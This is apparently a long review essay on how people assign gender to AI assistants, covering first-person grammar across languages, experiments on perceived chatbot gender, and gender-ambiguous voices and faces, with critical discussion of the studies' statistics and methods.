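Here o is the number of people who gave a particular answer for one pronoun, and e is the number expected if they had answered as they did for 私. The result was 26 for "watashi" in hiragana, 486 for "atashi" and 1,928 for "boku". These figures exaggerate the effect of the masculine pronouns. Few people called 私 masculine, so e is very small for that answer, and dividing by it gives a very large number. If e were 5 and o were 100, that answer alone would contribute 95²/5 = 1,805. The direction of the effects is clear, but the statistic doesn't reliably show their relative size.

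For the other five pronouns, the researchers also counted words in the participants' descriptions that suggested formality or region.

| Pronoun | Perceived gender | Perceived age | Formal | Casual | Rural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| watakushi | Divided | Middle-aged | 124 | 5 | 0 |
| atakushi | Feminine | Adult | 85 | 9 | 2 |
| uchi | Feminine | Young | 12 | 69 | 62 |
| jibun | Masculine | Adult | 69 | 18 | 4 |
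| washi | Masculine | Older | 21 | 49 | 9 |

The researchers expected "watakushi", a more formal relative of "watashi" (私), to be neutral too. But more people called it feminine, and more called it masculine, than did so for "watashi".

The results for region are much weaker than those for gender, age and formality. Only "uchi" clearly suggested a place. The researchers say that "washi" evokes an older man from the countryside, but only nine mentions support the rural part. They also class Kinki as rural, although it includes the city of Osaka. People from Kinki found the "uchi" version slightly more like themselves than people from Kanto did (2.08 against 1.76 on a five-point scale). The researchers had predicted differences between the two regions in perceived gender, but found none.

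Fujii and colleagues suggest that 私 may have seemed somewhat feminine because ChatGPT is polite, and Japanese stereotypes link polite and modest speech with women. They add that 60% of the participants were women, who may have read their own gender into an ambiguous speaker. The experiment can't separate these explanations from the effect of the pronoun, because all ten versions included a pronoun. Japanese speakers often leave it out, and a version without "I" would have shown how feminine ChatGPT's polite style seems by itself. Putting the pronoun in every reply probably also made people notice it more than they would in ordinary use.

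The researchers still think 私 and わたし are worth trying for an assistant meant to avoid gender. But they advise designers to run a manipulation check first, which means asking users what gender they perceive the assistant to have.

### Ways to avoid the choice

Polish marks the speaker's gender in the verb, so leaving out the pronoun doesn't help. When an assistant reports "I found three creams", the ordinary forms of "I found" are "znalazłem" for a man and "znalazłam" for a woman.

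The best way to avoid marking gender is usually to rephrase. "Udało mi się znaleźć trzy kremy" means "I managed to find three creams", but is literally closer to "it worked out for me to find them", so the verb has the same form for every speaker. This is everyday Polish, and few users would notice that the assistant was avoiding gender. But Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski consider it very hard to avoid every gendered adjective and participle in Croatian or Russian, and Polish has the same problem. An assistant that uses "udało mi się" for everything also starts to sound strange. Spanish is easier, since "me alegra ayudarte" ("it makes me happy to help you") is a natural replacement for "estoy encantado".

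The present tense also avoids marking gender in Polish, as in "Polecam te trzy kremy" ("I recommend these three creams"). This sounds natural, but it leaves out the search. That is a serious limitation for an assistant that books tickets or edits files, because users need to know what it has already done. Adjectives still mark gender, so "I am ready" is either "jestem gotowy" (masculine) or "jestem gotowa" (feminine).

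Switching to the present tense doesn't remove gender marking in Hindi, and it adds gender marking in Hebrew. *Gender bias in ChatGPT* describes a 2012 test in which Google Translate put "I wash the dishes" into the Hebrew feminine and "I wash the car" into the masculine. A Hebrew assistant would do better with the past tense, where "matzati" ("I found") has the same form for every speaker.

An impersonal construction, such as "Znaleziono trzy kremy" ("three creams were found"), leaves out the speaker. Wróblewska and Żuk list the same kind of form among the options for gender-inclusive Polish. It is correct and has no gender, but it sounds like a results page or an official notice. It is also a bad way to apologise, because "Popełniono błąd" ("a mistake was made") leaves open who made the mistake.

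Polish also has a neuter, which would give "Znalazłom trzy kremy". Bożena Żmigrodzka, in *Nowe zastosowania form czasownikowych 1. i 2. os. lp. rodzaju nijakiego* (2016), writes that people find such forms so odd that linguists have debated whether they are correct. Writers have traditionally used these forms for talking objects, such as the sun in a story by Henryk Sienkiewicz. Internet users in the discussions she studied complained that the neuter makes a person sound like a thing or a child.

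The first of these objections is much weaker for software, because software is a thing. The Polish translation of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* even uses the neuter for conscious programs, one of which shouts "Wygrałom!" ("I won!"). Żmigrodzka thinks the neuter works very well in the first person. It works less well in the third person, because the Polish nouns for these characters are masculine or feminine and the text keeps switching between genders.

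The novelist Jacek Dukaj invented a new gender for his post-human characters, with forms such as "robiłum" ("I was doing"). Following that pattern, an assistant would say "Znalazłum trzy kremy" ("I found three creams"). Żmigrodzka finds these forms even stranger than the neuter but free of its insulting associations. Some Poles who are neither men nor women already use Dukaj's forms or the neuter for themselves. A popular assistant could make both sets of forms more familiar, but it could also make them sound like machine speech.

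A slash, as in "znalazłem/am", is a more conventional compromise. ChatGPT used one in some of the Croatian reviews, writing "dobio/la" for "received". This makes sense for a reviewer who could be a man or a woman, but when an assistant uses it for itself, it suggests that one of the two forms must be right. It is also awkward to read aloud.

Finally, the maker can let users decide. A user might write "Mów o sobie w rodzaju żeńskim" ("Talk about yourself in the feminine"), after which the assistant says "Znalazłam trzy kremy". This sounds natural, but the assistant now has a grammatical gender, and it may not keep to the one the user chose, as Stas found.

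Instructions may also be less reliable than training. Wróblewska and Żuk had language models rewrite Polish texts to include women as well as men. The score, from 0 to 100, combined the share of a model's changes that were right with the share of necessary changes it made. The best model, Bielik-11B, scored 0.5 without guidance, about 3 with detailed guidelines and 69 after training on examples. Bielik-11B is a small model, and rewriting a whole text is harder than keeping to one verb ending, so a leading assistant should do much better with an instruction. But even if a setting worked perfectly, the maker would still have to choose a default form for users who never change it.

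## What gender do people give a text assistant that is meant to have none?

Grammar alone can give a text assistant a gender. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a menstrual-health chatbot designed to have no gender still used the feminine "karungi" ("I will do") in Urdu. English offers far fewer cues. ChatGPT has no human name, users hear a voice only if they turn one on, and it answers that it has no gender if they ask. People who think of it as a man or a woman must be going by what it does, how it writes, or what they already expect of a talking machine.

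### Male, if people have to choose

Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, ran five studies with 1,552 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They preregistered all five, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

In the first study, 501 people watched a video of about a minute in which ChatGPT explained evolution, drafted an email, helped with Python code or summarised a news article. Half of them then had to call ChatGPT either male or female, and 75% said male. The other half rated its gender on an eight-point scale. Wong and Kim chose a scale without a midpoint so that people with a faint association couldn't hide it by choosing the middle. The average rating was 4.00, the mildest answer on the male side. An average of 4.5 would have shown no lean.

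The paper labels 1 on this scale "definitely female" and 8 "definitely male", which would make 4.00 a female lean. These labels are almost certainly reversed, because Wong and Kim treat low scores as male throughout, and the two-way question in the same study gave a clear male result.

The result nearly disappeared in the second study, which used different answer options. Wong and Kim showed 201 people a video of ChatGPT explaining Hegel's philosophy, and offered half of them "neutral" as a third answer. In that half, 93% chose "neutral", 7% chose "male" and nobody chose "female". Wong and Kim report that "male" was significantly more common than "female", but only seven people chose it. The other half used a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, and their average was 3.90. The totals in the paper imply that only 20 of the 201 people leaned either way.

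Across the paper's five studies, 1,289 people leaned towards a gender, and 71% of them leaned male. But 801 of the 1,289 had no neutral answer available, so the 71% shows which gender people tend to guess but gives little indication of how many would have guessed if they had been given a neutral option.

In two further studies, Wong and Kim asked people to give ChatGPT a human first name, and used the word "gender" only at the end, when they asked which gender the name suggested. The first group, of 400 people, knew only that ChatGPT was "an artificial-intelligence chatbot that can hold conversations with humans". They classed 275 of their names as male, 66 as female and 59 as neither, so 81% of the gendered names were male. In a second group of 150, who had first watched ChatGPT summarise an article, the share was 85%.

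The most popular name in both groups was Chad, which sounds like "ChatGPT". Wong and Kim so removed every name that began with "Ch", but 78% and 83% of the remaining gendered names were still male. They also worried that people might misreport the gender of a name to avoid looking biased, so they checked the names against US birth records and got nearly the same result. Some people seem to have been thinking of a type of character as much as a gender. Three people in the larger group chose Hal, presumably after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and two chose Einstein.

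In the last study, Wong and Kim showed 300 people a video of ChatGPT either summarising the article or giving a user emotional support, as a therapist might. Ratings on the eight-point scale averaged 4.13 for the summary and 4.83 for the emotional support, which is on the female side of the middle. Only 31% of those who watched the emotional support placed ChatGPT on the male side. One short video was enough to reverse the male default, the tendency to perceive an assistant without gender cues as male. But both averages were within half a point of the middle, so neither video gave people a strong impression of a man or a woman.

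### What implicit measures add

Asking for a name is an implicit measure, because researchers infer the perceived gender from the answer to a different question. This makes it harder for people to give the answer they think they ought to give. But most English first names belong mainly to one gender, so asking for a human name comes close to forcing a choice, which is also the problem with the two-way question.

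Another kind of implicit measure uses reaction times. The best-known example is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. A simple version for ChatGPT would have two rounds. In round A, participants press the left key for male words and for words to do with ChatGPT, and the right key for female words. In round B, the ChatGPT words move to the right key, with the female words. People who associate ChatGPT with men should find round A easier and answer faster. The score is:

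D = (average time in round B − average time in round A) / standard deviation of all the times

The standard deviation measures how much the times vary. If someone averages 700 milliseconds in round A and 740 in round B, with a standard deviation of 160, then D is 40/160 = 0.25, a modest association with men. A score of 0 means no association.

Such a score measures how closely someone associates two ideas, which is different from what they believe. A person who knows that most programmers are men may associate computers with men without thinking that ChatGPT is a man.

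*A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) reports that Han and colleagues (2025), in *He or She?*, found a male default for gender-neutral chatbots on both explicit and implicit measures. The default's strength varied with the occupation in which people encountered the chatbot, which supports Wong and Kim's finding that the job matters. The result also makes it less likely that the default comes only from how researchers word their questions.

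Steeds and colleagues (2026) tested whether the association fades as people get used to a chatbot. The subtitle of their paper, *Is ChatGPT Gender-Neutral?*, gives the result: "Implicit Stereotyping Persists Over Time and With Experience". The association could still have weakened somewhat, but the result counts against the hope that familiarity alone will make ChatGPT neutral in people's minds.

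The choice of measure can also change the result. In *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, researchers introduced robots with masculine, feminine or neuter wording. Participants rated the robots' gender about the same with all three wordings, but they tended to choose more male names, and fewer names that described a function, after masculine wording than after neuter wording.

### Seven levels, from "very masculine" to "very feminine"

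Wong and Kim's participants watched someone else's conversation, whereas Fadaei and colleagues had people chat with a model themselves and varied how masculine or feminine the model's writing was meant to be.

In October 2026 the researchers recruited 1,060 US adults through Prolific, with a mix of sex, age and ethnicity close to that of the US population. Each person had five three-minute chats with one of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Participants knew from the start that they were talking to an AI. Each chat was about commuting, relationships, sports or a topic of the participant's choice. After excluding failed chats, the researchers analysed 5,264, which typically had five exchanges each.

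Before each chat, software drew a random number from 0 to 6 and put it in the model's instructions. The instructions defined 0 as very masculine language, 3 as neither masculine nor feminine, and 6 as very feminine, but gave no examples, so each level's style depended on the model. They also told the model to write like a real person in an informal chat, use at most 200 characters per message, avoid emojis, and never give a name or gender. Afterwards, the participant rated the model on the same seven levels and wrote a short explanation. The table gives the results.

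| Level in the model's instructions | Average rating | Standard deviation | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: very masculine | 1.76 | 1.44 | 2 |
| 1: moderately masculine | 1.98 | 1.36 | 2 |
| 2: slightly masculine | 2.27 | 1.40 | 2 |
| 3: neither masculine nor feminine | 2.73 | 1.30 | 3 |
| 4: slightly feminine | 3.52 | 1.34 | 3 |
| 5: moderately feminine | 3.88 | 1.45 | 4 |
| 6: very feminine | 4.27 | 1.49 | 5 |

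The average rating rose at every step, so the instructions worked, but the averages spanned only about two and a half of the six points the instructions covered. On average, people rated a model instructed to be "very masculine" as roughly "slightly masculine".

Fadaei and colleagues suggest that this compression may have arisen because participants meant something different by "slightly" and "very", disagreed with each other, or were reluctant to endorse a stereotype. The ends of the scale also produce some compression automatically. Someone who misjudges a "very masculine" model can only err in the feminine direction, because the scale has nothing below 0. Individual ratings varied a lot (standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.5), so this effect could be substantial.

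The most important figure for the male default is the average rating of 2.73 for "neither masculine nor feminine". This is 0.27 below the midpoint, more than five times the standard error of 0.048, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the lean towards masculine is small. The average would be the same if 73 people in 100 had chosen the midpoint and the other 27 had chosen "slightly masculine". The median rating was 3, the midpoint.

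The largest step in the table, 0.79, is from "neither" to "slightly feminine". Fadaei and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the seven averages, which in its general form is:

rating = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the level in the instructions, L and U are the lowest and highest ratings the curve approaches, k is its steepness, and m is the level at which it is halfway between L and U. They estimated m at 3.44 (95% confidence interval 3.23 to 3.72), where 3 would mean no lean. The close fit is not very impressive, since the curve has four adjustable numbers and only seven points to match. But the raw averages show the same shift. With straight lines between neighbouring averages, the rating reaches 3 about a third of the way from "neither" to "slightly feminine".

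The two extremes, by contrast, were almost equally far from the midpoint, with "very masculine" scoring 1.24 below it and "very feminine" 1.27 above. If participants had just preferred the masculine side of the scale, both extremes should have shifted too. A default should matter most when other cues are weak, which matches the results in the table. The models may also have written slightly masculine text when they aimed for neutral, which would produce the same pattern, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

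### Topics, participants and cues

Under masculine instructions, people rated the models as most masculine when the chat was about sports and least masculine when it was about relationships. Commuting and free conversation fell in between, and the order was the same for all three models. Towards the feminine end, the differences between topics mostly disappeared.

Women and men gave similar ratings at the extremes, but in the middle women rated the models as slightly more masculine than men did. For the "neither" level the p-value was 0.047, just under the 0.05 threshold, so this is weak evidence by itself. The result still counts against Fujii and colleagues' suggestion that people may read their own gender into an ambiguous speaker, because American women should then have rated the models as more feminine than men did.

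Users may still treat an assistant differently when they perceive it as sharing their gender. Ibrahim, Telle and colleagues (2026), in *Gender similarity effects in human-AI interaction*, surveyed 933 people and found that men treated AI in a more human way if they perceived it as male, and women if they perceived it as female. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show which came first.

Participants' explanations in the chat experiment suggest that they were responding at least partly to writing style. Models given feminine instructions wrote longer messages, with "aww", "oooh" and endearments such as "sweetie". People called this style warm or cheerful, though some found it annoying. Models given masculine instructions wrote shorter, more direct messages, which some people called logical and others rude. One participant described a "very masculine" Mistral model as a "gym bro". GPT-5.5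 seemed less exaggerated than the other models, but one person rated it "slightly feminine" because it said "honey".

A model's apparent knowledge could outweigh its writing style. One participant rated a "very feminine" model as "slightly masculine", citing its knowledge of mixed martial arts and saying it sounded "like my husband or brother". Others doubted their own reasoning. One who had taken football as a masculine cue added that she was a woman and had watched a game the day before. The researchers didn't count how often each cue appeared, so these selected examples don't show which cue mattered most.

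The experiment is good evidence that current models can make text sound masculine or feminine without a name or a voice. It is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, because the "neither" level was itself an instruction, and Fadaei and colleagues warn against treating it as the models' normal style. Ordinary assistants also don't usually write like someone texting a friend. The 200-character limit may have contributed to the masculine lean, since participants read short, direct messages as masculine. The ban on emojis may have had a similar effect.

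More importantly, the instructions told participants to judge the AI's gender. They had to do so five times and justify each answer, and they couldn't ask the model directly, so anyone in their position would look for clues. The ratings therefore show what people conclude when they look, but not how often users think about an assistant's gender unprompted.

### How often people think of gender unasked

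Verasight's *Most Americans say ChatGPT has no gender* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults, in which 82% said ChatGPT had no gender, 7% said it was female and 5% said it was male. The gap between female and male is small enough to be chance, but the results show no sign of a male default. ChatGPT had been able to speak aloud for some time by then, so some respondents may have had a particular voice in mind.

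This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments. The survey asked what people "believe" ChatGPT is, and most people know that software has no gender but can still picture a man. A question about belief probably misses many such impressions, and a forced choice creates some new ones.

People's unprompted behaviour is better evidence, but there isn't much of it. Few users seem to name their assistants. In a Verasight survey of 353 Americans in September 2025, 16% had given their AI a name or nickname in the previous 30 days, whereas Wong and Kim's participants all had to invent one. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) examined how people write about language models in health on platforms including TikTok and Reddit, and found that most references treated the models as non-human. Neither source measured gender, but both suggest that many people don't think of a chatbot as enough of a person to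 need a gender.

Lai and Tang (2026), in *Beyond or within the binary*, interviewed twelve people in China aged 18 to 27 who all used AI every day. The interview made several of them notice that they had given an assistant a gender. One woman said that she had never thought of it as having an image, but that now she was asked, she did expect "something like a female figure". Her answer can't establish whether she already had this impression or formed it in response to the question.

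Language may be part of why they hadn't noticed. In spoken Mandarin, "he", "she" and "it" are all pronounced "tā", so people can talk about an assistant for years without choosing between them. An English speaker has to choose every time, even if the choice is usually "it".

### How people fill the gap

Lai and Tang's interviewees mostly drew on familiar types of people. A law student compared the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which he found good at structured outlines, to a "science/engineering guy". He compared its rival Kimi, which he preferred for polishing prose, to a "liberal arts girl". He admitted this was his own stereotype. A man who used AI for psychological counselling said it resembled a mother or an older sister.

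The task affected the gender people gave the assistant more than anything else did. People who were coding, writing papers or analysing data tended to see the assistant as a genderless or somewhat masculine tool. One researcher said AI seemed genderless to him because he used it for formal work. When people wanted comfort or company, they overwhelmingly imagined a woman. The same person could therefore give the same assistant different genders depending on the task.

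Some users chose the gender deliberately. A woman who wanted to understand a man she had a crush on decided to treat ChatGPT as male, because "a guy understands a guy better". She never told it to act like a man, but felt that its answers took a man's point of view. She may have been right, since her questions were about how a man thinks, or she may have read the answers that way because she expected to.

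Twelve interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Eight of the interviewees studied or worked in library and information science, and the researchers recruited partly through personal networks. Some of the assistants also weren't neutral. Every interviewee had used Doubao, a ByteDance chatbot whose avatar is a cartoon woman. One said the picture constantly reminded her that it was a girl, though another said people forget the picture the longer they use the app. The interviews are most useful for the reasons people gave, which closely resemble those given by the Americans in Fadaei and colleagues' experiment.

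People can assign a gender even when they have only a name to go on. Ashley Martin and Malia Mason, who ran the research on the self-driving car "Miuu", meant its name to sound gender-neutral. According to Reese, participants still assumed that Miuu was a "he" or a "she". "Even if I took away gendered information, people still use gender," Martin said. She doesn't say how many participants did this or which gender they chose more often, so the result is evidence that people assign a gender, but not that they favour a male one.

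### Why male?

One explanation is that people treat men as the standard human being and women as a special case, so they assume anything vaguely like a person is male until something indicates otherwise. *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman* traces this tendency back more than 30 years, to experiments with written descriptions of people, and lists later experiments in which participants tended to see ambiguous faces, bodies and hands as male. Wong and Kim mention a similar bias for the faces people see in electrical outlets and kettles.

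This fits the naming study in which participants were told almost nothing about ChatGPT and still mostly chose men's names for it. But it doesn't by itself explain why giving emotional support made ChatGPT seem female, unless people see comforting someone as a sign of a woman.

Wong and Kim prefer an explanation based on tasks. Stereotypes link men with competence and women with warmth, so a chatbot that summarises articles seems male and one that consoles people seems female. This explanation predicted the reversal and fits what the Chinese users said. But the task made little difference to the names, which weakens the explanation. The male share was 81% among people who had seen no demonstration and 85% among those who had watched ChatGPT summarise an article. Many in the first group probably knew what ChatGPT was for, though, and the words "artificial intelligence" may themselves suggest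 a male-dominated field.

Writing style clearly matters too, since Fadaei and colleagues changed the ratings by two and a half points by varying style while choosing topics at random. Wong and Kim suggest that men may have written most of ChatGPT's training data, making its ordinary style sound male. That could explain some of the male lean in conversations, but it is unlikely to explain the names people chose before reading any of its text. Style may also account for part of the reversal that Wong and Kim attribute to the task, because a chatbot that comforts someone usually writes warmly. Showing people blunt advice about grief and warm help with Python would separate the effects of style and task.

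Forced-choice questions explain why the male default looks large in some studies and small in others. "Male" answers fell from 75% to 7% when Wong and Kim added a neutral option, although the video was different too. But the format can't explain why people lean male, since a forced choice should split them roughly in half if they had no association at all. Most likely, many people weakly associate chatbots with men, but they rarely act on this association unless someone makes them choose, and a warm tone or a request for comfort can easily reverse it.

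## Can a voice, a face or a choice of settings be neutral?

A text assistant can leave out most gender cues, but a spoken one needs a voice, and most voices sound like a woman's or a man's. Some designers have tried to make voices and faces that are hard to identify as male or female. Others let the user choose.

### How to make an ambiguous voice

The best-known attempt at a neutral voice is Q, which the creative agency Virtue and the festival organisation Copenhagen Pride launched in March 2019. Q was a set of recordings with no working assistant behind it. Carpenter, the project's research adviser, describes it in *Project Q* as a proof of concept.

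Q's designers mainly adjusted pitch, which depends on how many times per second the vocal folds vibrate. Mooshammer and Etzrodt give averages of 100 to 120 hertz (vibrations per second) for men and 200 to 220 for women, with a relatively ambiguous range of about 145 to 165. The designers aimed for 145 to 175 hertz and ended up at around 153, according to Fox 29's *Meet Q, the first genderless voice assistant*.

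Accounts of the recordings differ. Dezeen's *Q is the world’s first gender-neutral voice technology* mentions five voices, Carpenter mentions six people, and the Futures Centre mentions 24 voices. The engineers set out to blend several speakers, but Carpenter writes that listeners preferred a single human voice altered by software.

More than 4,500 people rated versions of the voice from 1 (male) to 5 (female). The Futures Centre reports that 50% heard the winning version as neutral, 26% as masculine and 24% as feminine. Sources differ on who these people were. Dezeen describes a Europe-wide survey, whereas Carpenter writes that the respondents lived in Denmark, the UK and Venezuela and identified as nonbinary. If she is right, the result may not hold for other listeners, who could be less ready to hear a voice as neither male nor female.

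Pitch is only part of what makes a voice sound male or female. The throat and mouth also strengthen certain frequencies, called formants. Men have longer vocal tracts on average, so women's formants are about 1.15 to 1.2 times as high as men's. If an engineer lowers a woman's pitch to 150 hertz and leaves the formants alone, many listeners may still hear a woman with a deep voice.

Intonation matters too. *Breaking the Binary* (De Cet, Obaid and Torre, 2025) reviews 36 studies that used ambiguous voices and compares them with the advice of voice teachers who help people sound more androgynous. These teachers work on pitch, resonance, how heavy or light the voice sounds, and prosody, which includes melody, loudness and speed.

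Many researchers changed only the pitch. In one study in the review, they lowered a synthetic female voice by three semitones. Lowering a voice by n semitones changes its pitch as follows:

new pitch = old pitch × 2^(−n/12)

A voice at 200 hertz would drop to about 168, just above the ambiguous range. A more sophisticated method uses speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how individual people sound. Engineers average men's and women's embeddings, generate speech from the result, and check that gender-recognition software can't easily classify it.

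### Ambiguous or genderless?

Q's makers called it the first genderless voice. Sutton (2020), in *Gender Ambiguous, not Genderless*, argues that no voice can be genderless, because listeners assign gender and the sound itself has none. A designer can make a voice hard to classify, but can't stop listeners from trying to assign it a gender.

Sutton also worried that people might think a genderless voice was the solution, because UNESCO's report on sexism in voice assistants came out in the same year as Q. She objects that listeners also infer gender from the rest of the design, so an ambiguous voice achieves little if the product has a woman's name or mostly talks about topics people associate with women.

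Researchers have been slow to settle on a term. Of the 36 studies in De Cet and colleagues' review, 19 called their voice "gender-neutral" and five "gender-ambiguous", and only five defined the term they used. The reviewers recommend "ambiguous", though two of them have since returned to the question in De Cet, Hope and Torre's *Queer, Nonbinary, or Ambiguous?*

A voice may be called "ambiguous" because each listener is unsure of its gender, or because each is sure but different listeners disagree. The review includes definitions of both kinds. The difference matters for a company that doesn't want users to think of its assistant as a woman or a man. If half of them are sure they hear a woman and the other half are sure they hear a man, the voice is ambiguous in the second sense, but the company has failed to achieve its aim with any user.

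Still, an ambiguous voice can make people less inclined to assign a gender. *Hearing Ambiguity* (De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants listened to a voice and sketched the robot they imagined. Those who heard an ambiguous voice were less likely to give the robot a gender than those who heard a masculine or feminine one. Another team found a similar effect even for robots with stereotypically masculine or feminine features, which suggests that other cues don't always override the voice.

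### Why an average can mislead

Mooshammer and Etzrodt tested an ambiguous voice on 343 German speakers in 2020. They changed the pitch and formants of one synthetic Google voice to make male, female and ambiguous versions, and called all three "Kim", a name used for both men and women in German. Each participant heard one version give a fact about airplanes, love or penguins, which the researchers chose as a male, a female and a neutral topic.

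Participants then rated the voice from 1 (male) to 5 (female). The ambiguous version averaged 2.82, close to the midpoint of 3, but only 20% of listeners chose 3. Another 46% placed the voice on the male side and 34% on the female side.

An average near the midpoint therefore doesn't show that people hear a voice as neutral. Suppose ten people rate each of three invented voices on the same scale:

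| Voice | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Share choosing 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.1 | 40% |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 2 | 0% |

All three have a perfectly neutral average, but everyone who hears voice C is certain of its gender. The ambiguous Kim had a standard deviation of 1.26, which puts it between B and C. It was much closer to B, because most listeners who leaned one way chose "rather male" or "rather female". Only about a quarter of all listeners chose an end of the scale, compared with about 90% for the clearly male and female versions.

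The midpoint label, "neither/I cannot judge", also groups people who heard a neutral voice with people who could not judge. Separate ratings of how masculine, how feminine and how ambiguous a voice sounds would be better, because they would distinguish a voice that seems both masculine and feminine from one that seems neither.

The topic's effect was less straightforward than Sutton's argument suggests. Whether Kim talked about airplanes, love or penguins made no significant difference to the perceived gender of the ambiguous voice. But people who considered their topic feminine rated the voice about two points more female than people who considered theirs masculine. Mooshammer and Etzrodt conclude that the topic's effect depends on how each listener sees it. That's plausible, since the topics were only mildly gendered, with airplanes averaging 2.38 and love 3.58 on the same scale. But participants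 rated the voice and the topic in the same questionnaire, so hearing Kim as a woman could also have made the topic seem more feminine.

Listeners' own gender and their views on gender roles had no detectable effect. Older people heard the voice as slightly more female, but only 113 participants heard the ambiguous version and the p-value was 0.048, so this is weak evidence.

### Do people dislike ambiguous voices?

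Listeners found the ambiguous Kim less warm than the female version and warmer than the male one, but gave it the lowest scores of the three for traits associated with competence. The differences were small, and only the one from the female voice was statistically significant.

In *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency*, Mohsenin and Munz (2024) report five preregistered studies with 3,684 adults, in which people rated products lower when the narrator's voice was ambiguous than when it was clearly male or female. They attribute this to "social disfluency", the unease listeners feel when they can't easily categorise a speaker, which then lowers their opinion of whatever the speaker is describing.

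In one of two early experiments that Mohsenin (2021) presented on a poster, about 200 people heard descriptions of two similar brands of toothpaste, one in a female voice and the other in a version of that voice lowered in pitch to make its gender ambiguous. People rated the toothpaste they heard about first at an average of 5.10 out of 7 if the voice was ambiguous and 5.42 if it was female. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation and fell just short of significance (p = 0.064). The effect was clearer when Mohsenin compared each person's two ratings, but only for those who heard the ambiguous voice first.

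In the other experiment, 109 people all heard the same recording of an altered voice. Those who found the voice more ambiguous liked the toothpaste less, with a correlation of −0.22. They all heard the same edit, so a flaw in it can't by itself explain why they differed. But the correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in liking, and people in a bad mood may have judged both the voice and the toothpaste more harshly.

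Mohsenin and Munz think the best explanation for the dislike is that people aren't used to ambiguous voices, and they expect it to fade with exposure. If they're right, people who regularly use an assistant with an ambiguous voice should penalise it less over time, and should become more tolerant of other ambiguous voices too. Companies would then have an incentive to wait, because the first to adopt an ambiguous voice would face most of the dislike, while its competitors could adopt one after customers were used to the sound. Apple added an ambiguous option for Siri in English in 2022.

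However, people may like a voice less before they get used to it. In *The uncanny valley of familiarly unfamiliar voices*, researchers played recorded sentences to 238 university students. Compared with new voices, the students liked voices more if they had already heard them eight times, but less if they had heard them two or five times. The experiment wasn't about ambiguous voices, but if the same applies to them, people could like them less after a few encounters. That would hardly affect an assistant people talk to every day, but it could be a bigger problem for station announcements, one of the uses Virtue had in mind for Q.

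How good a voice sounds may matter more than whether it is ambiguous. In *Hearing Ambiguity*, De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues had 222 people in the UK, split equally between men, women and non-binary people, rate six voices that listeners in an earlier study had judged ambiguous. All six voices spoke the same two sentences, in which a robot introduced itself as a museum guide. The table gives the average ratings on seven-point scales.

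| Voice | Pitch (hertz) | Accent | Trustworthiness | Human-likeness | Aversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable | 124 | British | 5.34 | 5.42 | 2.13 |
| Blue | 174 | American | 4.47 | 3.38 | 3.44 |
| Can_2 | 158 | American | 4.26 | 2.73 | 3.66 |
| Can_1 | 138 | American | 4.10 | 2.09 | 3.94 |
| Mini | 249 | Indian | 3.93 | 2.75 | 3.92 |
| Sam | 143 | American | 3.72 | 1.84 | 4.46 |

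Listeners trusted Fable far more than Sam, although both voices were supposedly ambiguous in gender. Fable also sounded by far the most human and was the only voice with a British accent, which may have helped with a British audience. Its pitch is close to the male average, so some listeners may have heard a man. The questionnaire had no question about gender, so there is no way to tell. The study also had no clearly male or female voices for comparison, so it can't show whether ambiguity itself lowered the ratings. It does show that results for one ambiguous voice are a poor guide to the others.

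Non-binary participants trusted the six voices less than men and women did. This is surprising because designers often promote such voices as inclusive. It also fits poorly with the familiarity explanation, since non-binary people have probably heard more ambiguous voices than most. De Cet and colleagues suggest that the voices may not have represented non-binary people well. They also write that telling participants about the ambiguity in advance made non-binary listeners more critical, but their results show the reverse for trust and aversion, where non-binary listeners who had not been told were the most negative group.

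Sam came last even though its developers had consulted non-binary and transgender people about how it should sound. In the developers' own survey of 1,010 people, non-binary participants rated it well above a masculine and a feminine voice for trust and intelligence. But it did badly against newer, more natural voices. There is good evidence that people rate ambiguous voices lower, but clumsy speech synthesis may explain part of the gap, and that part should shrink as the technology improves.

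### Faces, icons and names

Designers who give an assistant a face have a similar choice. Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026), in *The design of neutrality*, tested nine computer-generated faces at the University of Siena: three masculine, three feminine and three neutral. The researchers told 359 people from the US, the UK and Ireland that they were developing a virtual assistant and wanted feedback on a prototype. About a third of the participants were men, a third women and a third non-binary. Each participant rated every face for qualities such as leadership, compassion and likeability, and for their own willingness to interact with it.

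The gender of the face made no significant difference to any rating. Since the masculine and feminine faces hadn't produced a stereotype, the experiment can't show whether neutral faces would remove one. The researchers suggest that the gender cues were too subtle, since the faces had none of the usual hairstyles, makeup or clothing. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because it used only three faces of each kind and its analysis allowed for differences between individual faces.

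The participants' own gender mattered much more. Non-binary people rated their willingness to interact at 2.77 out of 7, compared with 4.20 for women and 4.52 for men. They were no keener on the neutral faces than on the others, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Most of the gaps between the groups disappeared once the researchers adjusted for scores for prejudice against women and men. This is hard to interpret because the non-binary participants had much lower prejudice scores than everyone else, which left few people with similar scores to compare across the groups.

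Reina and colleagues recommend offering a range of gender-diverse faces instead of searching for a neutral one. That may be sensible, but their experiment didn't test it, because participants couldn't choose from a range.

An assistant doesn't need a face. In an experiment with a bank's chatbot and 1,064 participants, most people chose an abstract icon for it, and their intention to use the chatbot did not change. Banking may suit a faceless assistant better than other uses do, because few customers want a personal relationship with a bank's chatbot.

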